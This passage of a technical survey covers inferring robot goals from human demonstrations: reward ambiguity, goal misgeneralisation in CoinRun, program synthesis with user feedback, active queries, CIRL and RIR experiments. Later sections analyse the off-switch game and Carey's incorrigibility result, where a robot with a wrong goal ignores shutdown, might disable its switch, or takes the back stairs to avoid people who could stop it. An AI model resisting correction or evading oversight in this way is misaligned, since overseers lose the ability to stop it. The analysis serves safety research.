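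The proof needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Informally, if changing a reward makes an action less attractive, changing it further in the same direction must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation tasks violate this condition. They also assume that the data single out one reward. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. The assumption explains much of the disagreement, because the potential of 10,000 can do damage only if the data fail to rule it out. The optimistic result is therefore a better guide for a system with a few well-chosen candidate goals than for one that can return any reward function.

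### Mistakes about what the person could have done

An observer can also be wrong about the person's options. If a robot doesn't see that a table blocks the direct path, it will treat a forced detour as a choice. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because they can't judge the cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst for their true reward among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot infers nearly the opposite reward. Some mistakes about the options do far less damage than others, so a designer who is unsure can choose to risk the less damaging ones.

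Irrational behaviour can sometimes reveal a goal that rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't show which one that is. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, but the observer has to know about the optimism to interpret this correctly.

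This suggests learning how people behave from cases where their goals are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this and can use gestures that don't perform the task. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, a gesture that reached towards the target without moving any object stood in for a human demonstration. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for ending up near the goal, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true reward, while every imitation method scored zero or less. However, someone has to supply examples with known rewards. When these examples did not cover the situations a robot later explored, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

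### Can simplicity separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot infer a person's preferences and irrationality together by assuming only that simpler explanations are better. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the behaviour $\pi$ completely and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$.

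Every reward function fits some planner, so the observer looks for the pair with the shortest computer program. Unfortunately, three useless pairs are very short:

- The planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person never makes a mistake.
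- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person dislikes everything they do.

Describing each pair takes little more than describing $\pi$. Any other pair that fits must also contain enough information to produce $\pi$, so its description can't be much shorter.

The opposite goal, paired with the opposite way of planning, also fits the behaviour. Someone who wants to check the cabinet and plans sensibly will walk past it, and so will someone who wants to avoid the cabinet but always does the opposite of what they want. The second description is barely longer than the first, since it only adds two minus signs. Watching the person in more rooms doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every room. This matters because, whatever policy the robot follows, some reward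 that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

To show that simplicity picks the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann need the true pair to be longer than the useless ones, and their argument for this has a gap. They argue that the true pair must be long because it has to specify every human bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a pair can be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The shortest description of the planets' movements is probably a few laws and some starting positions, rather than a list of where each planet was every night. If human behaviour is like the planets' movements in this respect, the useless pairs would have to contain the true pair's description and would come out slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann present their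 claim that the true pair is longer as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support.

Even if the objection is right, it doesn't help much in practice. The true pair would be shortest by only a few bits, more data would not increase that margin, and the mirror image could be shortest in a programming language that stores costs instead of rewards. A brain may also have no separate part that corresponds to a reward function, in which case the shortest description of someone's behaviour would not include one.

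Simplicity priors can still be useful in goal inference, because they compare goals under a planner that the designer has already chosen. Choosing the Boltzmann model, for example, rules out people who do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices "normative assumptions", and think that people must share some of them, because people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. A compromise is to start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner in 2019 but met significant practical difficulties.

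### The intended goal coincides with another cue

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted the training situations but was not the intended one.

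The agent was correctly rewarded for getting the coin, but it learned from rewards, not demonstrations, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about inferring goals from people. The cause is still the same as in the hotel where all the dirty sheets happened to be white. In both cases, two goals fit all the training data, and the system learned the wrong one.

*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises other games in which the same researchers found the effect. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in levels that had twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half were useless.

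A success rate can hide this kind of error by making it look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference could have come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An alternative agent that kept learning in the new levels without rewards went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

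More varied training works well when the designer knows what to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses the case where few training levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Suppose only one level in 1,000 has the coin away from the end. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training that maximises the average hardly penalises it. But in that one level it may lose all the reward. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the agent's reward there, and training that minimises the largest regret concentrates on such levels. The paper proves that goal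 misgeneralisation is possible when training maximises average reward, even if it comes close to the optimum, but not when training minimises the largest regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret. The method still needs a correct reward and at least some levels that separate the two goals, so it can't help if the goals coincide in every demonstration.

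Imitation learning has a similar problem, which de Haan and colleagues identified in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). A policy can learn to respond to something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions without causing them. The previous action is a common example, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) explains. Suppose an operator changes command every three seconds and the system records ten times a second. Repeating the last command then predicts the next one correctly 29 times out of 30. A policy that learned this rule would match the recordings closely, but when driving on its own it would repeat the same command until it hit a wall.

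De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies that rely on different combinations of features, then try them in the environment to find the right one. They tested it only in fairly simple artificial settings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) control how each demonstration starts, which helps reveal the features that do not affect the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a feature the expert uses. Their tests, balancing a pole and moving a simple arm, were also small.

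When goals are written as programs, a person can see that a program mentions "white" and object to the system using that cue. Nobody can read a goal like "run to the right" from the weights of a neural network.

### The goal is missing from the language

Suppose the direct path to the door passes an open window, and the person walks by the cabinet to avoid the draught. If the system can express only the goals "reach the door" and "cabinet, then door", both of its options are wrong. With $\beta = 1$, observing five detours raises the probability of "cabinet, then door" to 0.9998. The system gives no warning, because that goal predicts every walk perfectly.

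We can add the goal "reach the door without walking through a draught", with a prior of 0.05 taken from "reach the door", and have the draught add a penalty of 5 to the direct path. After the same five walks, "cabinet, then door" has a probability of 0.72 and the new goal has 0.28. The wrong goal is still more probable, but the result is now uncertain enough to justify a question or another demonstration with the window closed.

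*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats such gaps as unavoidable, since any list of features will miss something the expert cared about. But adding features lets in more wrong goals. Skalse and Abate describe the same dilemma in terms of removing reward functions. Leaving out strange ones, such as the one with a potential of 10,000, can protect the inference from small modelling errors, but only if the true reward is not left out too.

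A reasonable compromise is to keep the language small and check how well the best goal explains the behaviour in absolute terms. If the person also avoids a second draughty spot, with no cabinet nearby, that walk will have a low probability under every goal in the small language. This shows that something is missing, but not what. The check is less useful when a goal was inferred from inside walls, as some were in the earliest experiments with the inspection method, because a faulty goal there may come from a poor search instead of a poor language.

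### A rule that the demonstrations never tested

An office robot learns the goal "coffee, then mail" from recordings made at weekends. On weekdays it takes a shortcut through the meeting room and interrupts a meeting. The people who made the recordings would never have interrupted a meeting, but the room was empty at weekends, so they walked through it too.

The stricter goal, "coffee, then mail, and never through an occupied meeting room", gives every weekend recording exactly the same probability as the looser one. No number of weekend recordings can therefore distinguish the two goals, and the choice depends on the prior. If the extra rule takes 5 bits to write, a simplicity prior makes the looser goal 32 times as probable. RIR's bonus for strict goals doesn't help, because every motion in an empty office satisfies the rule and the bonus is $-\ln 1 = 0$. IRL has the same problem, since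 rewards for events that never happen can take any value without affecting the behaviour.

Sometimes the situation does come up, but the demonstrator isn't paying attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter, $\beta$. Suppose a person carries a cup along a path that earns a reward of 1 for being shorter but passes an open laptop. For someone who cares about the laptop, passing it carries a penalty of 3. With $\beta = 1$ for both features, that person would take the path with probability 0.12, compared with 0.73 for someone who doesn't care, so taking it is 6-to-1 evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. If the person was watching the cup and the laptop's $\beta$ is only 0.1, the first probability rises to 0.67, which is so close to 0.73 that the choice of path is hardly evidence about the laptop.

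The method uses low values for features that the first demonstrations left unclear and high values for new demonstrations in which the person has been told to attend to those features. This is more sensible than assuming that a person who overlooks a feature doesn't care about it, but it only works for features on the system's list. It is safer for people to state very important rules directly, as Watanabe and colleagues did with the coral.

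### Why competence makes a wrong goal worse

A robot that lacks a skill usually fails where people can see it. If the inspection robot can't get round a barrier, it stops in the hall and someone fetches it. But if it has learned to visit a spot when the task was to read the gauge there, it can complete what looks like a perfect round every night without reading the gauge. A skilled robot with the wrong goal also gets further before anyone intervenes, and it can overcome obstacles that would stop a clumsy one. Incompetence can be dangerous too, since a robot that falls down the stairs can hurt someone, but simple tests of whether the robot works will usually catch incompetence sooner than a wrong goal.

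*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent with a component that can reject bad subgoals before the agent acts on them, which reduces both goal misgeneralisation and failures of skill. The component works best on subgoals that the agent cannot reach. The end of a CoinRun level is easy to reach, so a feasibility check would probably not reject it.

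*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies the same concern to human override. It argues that the goal a system has actually acquired gives it an incentive to avoid being overruled, even if the intended goal was harmless. The argument is theoretical, and the paper cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues as evidence that systems can acquire the wrong goal. The phenomenon is well established in games, but those experiments do not show how often it happens when a system infers an explicit goal from a person.

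More demonstrations of the same kind mainly correct for chance. With $\beta = 0.2$, a person who only wants the door has about a 1% chance of taking the detour five times in a row. Someone avoiding a draught will take the detour every time, so repetition only makes the observer more confident in the wrong goal. Demonstrations in different rooms can separate rival rewards and misleading cues, and can test a rule if somebody includes a situation where it applies. They can reveal that the language is missing a word, but they can't supply it. If the person's habits differ systematically from the assumed model, the person may show those habits in every room.

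## Checking and correcting an inferred goal

People can catch some wrong goals before a robot acts on them. The person who gave the demonstration can read the inferred program, watch it run in a simulation, or answer questions about cases the demonstration left open. A robot can also treat the inferred goal as uncertain and leave risky decisions to a person.

### Showing the program to the person who taught it

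In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, Rajca and colleagues, 2025), 20 experienced soccer players with no programming background taught tactics to a computer. Each player stood on a lawn wearing a mixed-reality headset that showed virtual teammates and opponents. They acted out a tactic twice while explaining it aloud, and pressed buttons to pass or shoot. A vision-language model then used the video, button presses and transcript to write a program from a fixed library of actions and conditions.

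The program is a finite-state machine in which each state is an action and each transition depends on a condition, such as whether a passing lane is clear. For a tactic that lures a defender away from a teammate, it looks roughly like this:

```
move to either side of the field
wait until you have the ball
wait until the lane to the teammate or the goal is clear
if the lane to the teammate is clear: pass
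otherwise: shoot
```

Participants saw the program as a diagram, with boxes for actions and arrows for conditions, and never saw the code. They could highlight a part of the diagram and say what was wrong with it. An avatar then performed the program in simulation and explained each step aloud. Participants could pause it, mark a spot on the field and say, for example, that the player should run further to the side. The model used these comments to repair the program. Because time was short, participants could correct the diagram once and the performance once.

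According to the abstract, 14 of the 20 participants "successfully refined learned programs to match their intent", and 18 found correcting the programs easy. The 14 apparently include everyone whose programs improved on at least one of the study's two measures, so a program could count as a success without matching the participant's intent.

Participants measured correctness by watching three runs of the program and grading them against a list of things it should do. To measure completeness, they drew their own diagram of the tactic and compared it with the system's. The completeness score was the share of their boxes and arrows that the system's diagram also contained.

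| Measure | Average before feedback | Average gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 70% | 6.9 points (18 people) | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 77% | 16.7 points (12 people) | 0.03 |

The gains exclude people who scored 100% both before and after. Averaged over all 20 participants, the gains would be about 6 points for correctness and 10 for completeness. The p-values come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06 for completeness. The median change in correctness was 9.7 points, with a standard deviation of 22.4, which is possible only if feedback made some programs worse.

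Completeness is a lenient measure because unwanted boxes and arrows in the system's diagram don't lower the score. Participants also drew their own diagrams after seeing the system's versions, which may have influenced what they drew. When asked whether the result was accurate enough to teach someone else, they gave an average rating of 3.5 out of 7 before feedback and 4.6 after. This suggests one round of correction helps but often isn't enough.

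The failures explain some of this. In four cases, the program stopped partway because it was waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system couldn't tell the participant which condition it was. Two participants wanted curved runs, but the library had no command for them. Two others gave feedback that assumed the system remembered their original lesson, but the repair step had left out the original videos to save time, so the model deleted branches they wanted to keep. One participant ended with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short.

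The quality of the teaching seems to have mattered too. Of the ten participants whose programs scored above 80% on at least one measure, nine had explained the purpose of their actions and seven had described what to do if things went differently. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that movements alone are not enough to identify the goal.

### What a readable program can hide

The soccer study partly supports using readable programs as a safeguard. Sixteen of the 20 participants found the diagrams easy to understand, but five said the diagrams became hard to follow as they grew, often because of redundant parts.

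A mistake can be hard to notice even in a short program. Kim and colleagues print one version of the lesson for the luring tactic in which the player should shoot if there is a clear line to the goal and otherwise pass back. The program above checks the passing lane first, so it passes when both lanes are clear. Someone watching it would notice the difference only in a run where both lanes were clear.

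Three runs are a weak test for such cases. If a branch of the program runs in one game out of 20, there is an 86% chance that it won't run in any of three games. It would take 59 games to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Kim and colleagues added the completeness measure because the runs might not cover every branch. The diagram shows every branch, but the reader has to notice that the order of two conditions matters.

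A readable program also depends on its event detectors, as the coffee detector showed. The soccer programs avoided this problem because they read every player's exact position from the simulator. But Kim and colleagues also sketch a factory program in which a robot brings a worker a full bucket of parts and swaps it for the old one. Before the swap, the robot must "wait until HumanReady(worker)". Any reader would approve of that line, but the robot could still swap the buckets too early if the detector wrongly reports that the worker is ready.

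Suppose a camera model checks for the worker's signal ten times a second and wrongly detects it in some other movement once in every 1,000 checks. If the errors are independent, the robot has a 45% chance of starting the swap without permission during a one-minute wait. The program still helps because a tester can see from it which detector to examine. Testing that detector is easier than testing a network that turns camera images directly into movements, but reading the program does not replace the test.

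### Asking about cases where the goals disagree

A person's attention is limited, so it makes sense to use it on cases that distinguish between the remaining goals. The coffee-and-mail demonstration fitted four: "coffee, then mail", "both, in any order", "mail only" and "coffee only". Watching the person fetch coffee and deliver the mail again would not rule out any of them, because all four accept that history. Instead, the system can describe a history that only some of the goals accept and ask whether it would count as doing the job.

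It could begin with "mail, then coffee". If that is not acceptable, the goal must be "coffee, then mail". If it is, the system asks about mail alone and, if necessary, coffee alone:

| Actual goal | "Mail, coffee" acceptable? | "Mail" acceptable? | "Coffee" acceptable? | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then mail | no | not asked | not asked | 1 |
| Mail only | yes | yes | not asked | 2 |
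| Both, in any order | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Coffee only | yes | no | yes | 3 |

The system needs at most 3 questions, and an average of $(1+2+3+3)/4 = 2.25$ if the four goals are equally likely. No lower average is possible. Identifying the goal in two questions every time would require a question that splits the goals two against two, and no history of coffee and mail is acceptable under exactly two of them.

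Inverse planning can reduce the number of questions the system needs to ask. In the office with the desk in the middle, it had already used the long walk to assign a probability of 0.66 to "coffee, then mail" and 0.33 to "both, in any order". A "no" to the first question would settle the goal, while a "yes" would raise the probability of "both, in any order" to 0.99, and the system could reasonably stop there.

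All this assumes that the person answers correctly. If someone carelessly accepts "mail, then coffee", the system permanently discards the right goal. Treating an answer as strong evidence instead of proof would be safer, but it would take more questions.

### Choosing among thousands or millions of goals

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far. It looks for a history on which its current best guess and a rival disagree, then asks a teacher whether that history is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, along with any others that misclassify the history. If no such history exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking.

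For example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The learner's best guess is only that every pickup must eventually be followed by a delivery. The learner shows the teacher the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", which this guess allows. The teacher rejects the sequence, so the learner discards the guess. The teacher never has to read a formula, which matters because people without training find temporal logic difficult.

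Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. When the learner compared its guess with every other remaining candidate, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs, with up to 5.1 million candidates. Without restrictions on the possible histories, it needed an average of 16.2 answers, including ten about random histories at the start. In simulated environments, such as an office and a taxi service, it needed an average of 12.5.

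The learner risked stopping too early when it compared its guess with only the three highest-ranked rivals in each round, taking the shortest formulas first. It succeeded in 92 of 100 unrestricted runs but only 40 of 80 runs in the environments. The rivals were often the same goal written as a different formula, so there was no question to ask and the learner stopped.

The teacher could also give hints, such as saying that something required was missing. When the learner used hints to narrow its search, correct ones reduced the number of questions by up to 16%, but wrong ones could exclude the right formula. With wrong hints about the type of rule, the learner succeeded in only 74 of 100 unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 runs in the environments. When it used the same hints only to decide which rival formulas to check first, it still succeeded every time. A user's explanation is therefore more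 useful for choosing the next question than for ruling out formulas.

These experiments also show how little random testing can reveal. After the runs that stopped early, Roy and Huang tested the resulting formulas on random histories. In the unrestricted setting, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 300 tests exposed only 21 of 135, and the rest gave the wrong answer in at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs. Such rare errors can still be important, because a rule about occupied meeting rooms may also matter in only a few runs. A search for disagreements between candidate rules can find such a case directly, provided that the right rule is among them.

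The simulated teacher never made a mistake, and the learner knew the size of the target formula to within one symbol. When Roy and Huang raised the size limit by one more symbol for a larger target, the search produced 31.4 million formulas and needed 3.4 gigabytes of memory. They leave tests with people and noisy answers to future work.

In their 2026 work on reward machines, Shehab and colleagues instead choose pairs of histories. They look for a pair that leads to the same machine state according to half of the sampled candidates and to different states according to the other half, then check whether the expert acts differently after the two histories. If so, the histories must lead to different states, and the candidates that put them in the same state, about half of the total, are wrong. If the expert acts the same way, the pair rules out no candidates, because an agent can behave identically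 in two different states.

In the patrol through four rooms, the algorithm started with 1,152 candidates and compared up to 250 pairs each time it lengthened the histories by a step. When it used 200 candidates to choose the pairs, it had found the true machine in 29 of 30 trials by the time the histories were 13 steps long. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained at that point. An exhaustive search of histories up to 9 steps long also found the machine, but it had to store 414 million informative pairs, compared with 292,000 for the selective search. The selective search took about an hour, half as long as the exhaustive one.

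The saving is in computation, not human effort. Lengthening the histories from 6 to 13 steps allows up to 1,750 comparisons, and each still requires exact action probabilities, which a human demonstrator could not provide.

### Letting the robot stay unsure

A robot will ask questions only if it has a reason to care about the answers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds that reason into the robot's goal. It defines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The robot should find out what the person likes and want them to have it. If the person likes coffee, the robot should want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

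This gives the person a reason to teach instead of simply doing the task well. In an example from the paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Making two staples earns the person 1.02, but a robot that treats this as an expert demonstration will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each earns the person 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot will then make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

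An ordinary demonstration is therefore not always the best lesson. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 different reward functions, robots did better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, even though they still interpreted what they saw as expert behaviour. The best strategies for the person and the robot are hard to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that needs much less computation and doesn't assume a perfectly rational person. In the paper's larger problems, the simulated person also taught, and the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

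The same uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it continue or switch it off.

Suppose the office robot is considering the shortcut through the meeting room. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the shortcut is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always decides correctly, the good outcome still happens and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 8. In general, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

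$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

where $U$ is the value of the action to the person. Here it is the smaller of 8 and 4, which is 4. If the robot is certain that the action is good, the second term is zero and it gains nothing by waiting.

However, people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8 - 12e$, so the robot should wait only if the person is wrong less than a third of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasises that deference therefore depends on the robot's confidence in the person as well as in itself. We sometimes want a robot to ignore an order. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not stop because the toddler tells it to.

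A robot that learns little about what people want is not much use to them, so making it as unsure as possible is no solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced their usefulness more when they had more actions to choose from. The game assumes that the person's decision is the only new information available. If a robot could learn about the goal in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself.

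### When the right goal is not among the options

The argument for deference assumes the robot thinks its action might be bad. If the robot's language cannot express a rule about occupied rooms, the robot may be certain that the shortcut is worth 10. Waiting is then worth $10(1-e)$, which is less than 10 if the person ever makes a mistake. The robot will interpret an order to stop as a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can cause this. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of robots, a wrong sign turns the −50 into +54, so these robots take the risky action whatever the person tells them. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of all cases and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the best outcome is worth.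 Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robots have no reason to obey it.

The numbers are chosen to make the failure severe, so they are not evidence of how common such failures are. But the missing meeting-room rule could cause the same problem even without a bug.

One reply is to reserve some probability for goals nobody has thought of. If the office robot assigns a 5% chance that the shortcut is worth −20 for an unknown reason, it should wait for anyone who is wrong less than about 10% of the time. This is easy to add to the calculation, but the designer has to guess how likely and how harmful the unknown reasons are. The robot will ignore people if the guess is too low and keep interrupting them if it is too high.

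Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot should start by following orders for a fixed trial period, then check whether its model would have predicted those orders. A poor match would be a sign that the model is wrong. But the check only covers situations that come up during the trial. An office robot that spent its trial working at weekends would pass without ever encountering an occupied room.

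Carey argues that a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, ideally on one small piece of verified code instead of the whole reward model. In his example, hard-coding the robot to obey the command raises the best average result to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and then shuts down any robot that takes the risky one. Hard-coding still fails if the robot can avoid the places where people can stop it. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down instead of doing its job. If the reward only matches what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the shutdown button will make the robot avoid it.

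How much this matters depends on what the robot can plan. A button that cuts the power is probably enough for an office robot that chooses only the order of its errands. If the robot also chooses its route and expects people to interrupt it in the main corridor, it may learn to take the back stairs to avoid them.

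## How well inferred goals carry over to new situations

The main reason to infer a goal instead of copying movements is that a robot can then pursue the goal in situations where nobody has demonstrated the task. But a goal that carries over to a new room may still fail with new objects or a new colleague.

| What changes | Example for the office robot | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The coffee machine is in a different corner. | The program contains the machine's old position. |
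| Objects | The new office has two coffee machines, and pigeonholes instead of a mail tray. | The program doesn't specify which machine to use or what counts as delivering the mail. |
| Combination of subgoals | The robot has to water a plant between fetching the coffee and delivering the mail. | The controller for delivering mail has never started from beside the plant. |
| Partner | The colleague who used to hold the door has left. | The recordings contain no evidence of how anyone else would respond to the robot. |

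The layout changed only slightly in the inspection robot's unseen scene, since the obstacles moved but the four areas did not. To test new layouts and objects more fully, researchers can run the inferred program in many unseen scenes and count how often it achieves the goal. To test new combinations, they can call known subgoals in an order that nobody demonstrated, as Wang and colleagues did when they chained 14 robot movements. To test the program with a new partner, they need someone who does not appear in the recordings.

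### Right program, right behaviour, right result

Zandonati and colleagues measure success at three levels. Comprehension means that the inferred program is equivalent to the demonstrator's goal. Behavioural success means that a plan made with the program would achieve the true goal in a new scene if every movement went as planned. Physical success means that the robot achieves that goal when it carries out the plan.

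A correct program can fail at either of the later levels. In a crowded scene, the planner may not find a way to carry it out. Even with a good plan, a robot that must make eight grasps and succeeds at each 95% of the time will finish only 66% of its runs.

A wrong program can also produce the right behaviour. Suppose the goal is to put each block in the bowl of its own colour, but the system infers "put every block in the red bowl". If each test scene has two blocks, and each block is equally likely to be red or blue, both blocks are red in a quarter of the scenes. The wrong program has a 25% success rate only because those scenes contain no blue blocks.

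Comprehension avoids this problem but requires judging whether two programs mean the same thing. For their simulated tasks, Zandonati and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference program, and people checked its judgments.

### RIR on a simulated tabletop

Zandonati and colleagues tested RIR, which uses a planner to score candidate programs, with 35 tasks on a simulated tabletop seen from above. Of these, 25 were mainly spatial, such as moving all the red objects to the bottom-left corner. The other ten added more logic, such as "put the odd one out by colour at the top right". People recorded the demonstrations by controlling the simulated agent. The researchers then ran each inferred program with three new sets of objects, each in five random arrangements.

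Even the simple tasks are ambiguous. Suppose a person moves a red circle to the top-right corner, and the scene contains no other circles or red objects. The person could have meant "the red object", "the circle" or "the red circle", and the destination could be "top", "right", "top right" or "any corner", which makes 12 possible goals. A second demonstration in which a red box stays where it is rules out "the red object", but no number of correct demonstrations can rule out "top", because the top-right corner is always at the top.

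RIR can still collect evidence against "top" by taking into account where else the object could have gone. If the corner takes up a third of the top strip, someone who only wanted the object at the top would have a 1/27 chance of putting it in the corner three times in a row. This may explain why extra demonstrations helped RIR much more than they helped the version without planner scoring. The table gives the share of successful runs in unseen scenes, with standard errors.

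| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR | Without planner scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% ± 2.5 | 18.7% ± 2.2 |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% ± 4.4 | 22.4% ± 2.9 |
| Spatial with added logic | 3 | 24.0% ± 4.3 | 14.5% ± 4.0 |

The advantage on spatial tasks is too large to be due to chance. On the tasks with added logic, the 9.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5.9 if the two errors are independent, so it could be due to chance.

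Some of the logic tasks may be impossible to learn from three demonstrations. In one, the circles go to the top right if the scene contains a triangle, and otherwise the boxes go there. If half of all scenes contain a triangle, there is a 25% chance that all three demonstrations show the same branch. The learner then has no evidence that the other branch exists.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, wrote the first programs in both versions. The version without planner scoring also received the reconstructed scene and could revise its own answers, so the comparison is a fair test of planner scoring. However, a stronger model might find more of the right programs by itself, in which case planner scoring would help less. The tests also didn't compare RIR with behaviour cloning or an older inverse planning method, so they don't show how many fewer demonstrations RIR needs.

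Zandonati and colleagues also asked people to describe the goal of each task after watching one video, then revise their answer after watching two more. They analysed answers from 23 people, having excluded one who misunderstood the survey. People were far from perfect, and RIR with three demonstrations did better than people who had seen only one. When people and RIR had the same number of demonstrations and gave one answer each, people did better. RIR matched them when any of its five best programs could count as correct, and did better than them with ten, but this comparison favours RIR because people still had only one answer each. It does show that the right program was often among RIR's top candidates when RIR returned a different one, which suggests that asking the demonstrator a well-chosen question could help.

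### RIR on a real arm

The real-robot tests used four types of sorting and tidying task. For each demonstration, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled a robot arm for two to four minutes. The test scenes had new objects, new layouts and added clutter.

RIR found the right program for three of the four tasks after one demonstration, and for the same three after three demonstrations. Zandonati and colleagues ran three trials per task with different demonstrations, so the result does not depend on one lucky recording. But four tasks are very few. If they were a random sample of tidying tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the share that RIR can learn would run from about 19% to 99%.

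No baseline found the right program for any task. The baselines sometimes succeeded anyway, which Zandonati and colleagues attribute to coincidence, as with the two red blocks.

The paper gives two figures for RIR's behavioural success after one demonstration: 57% in one sentence, and 42% in a later sentence that reports a rise to 57% after three demonstrations. The 42% figure is probably right, because the same paragraph goes on to explain the rise and again gives 57% as the result after three demonstrations.

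RIR reached 42% after one demonstration and 57% after three. The abstract lists these as gains of 34 and 28 points, which implies baselines of 8% and 29%. But RIR without planner scoring reached only 10% after three demonstrations, so the 28-point gain must be over a stronger baseline. This was probably a version that also left the reconstructed scene out of the model's instructions, since that version did better. Planner scoring alone raised RIR's result after three demonstrations by 47 points.

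Leaving out the scene description improved a baseline. Zandonati and colleagues think the model had been fitting its programs too closely to the described scene, and that planner scoring prevents this. For example, a program that refers to "the object 12 centimetres from the edge" could describe a demonstration accurately but fail if someone moved the object.

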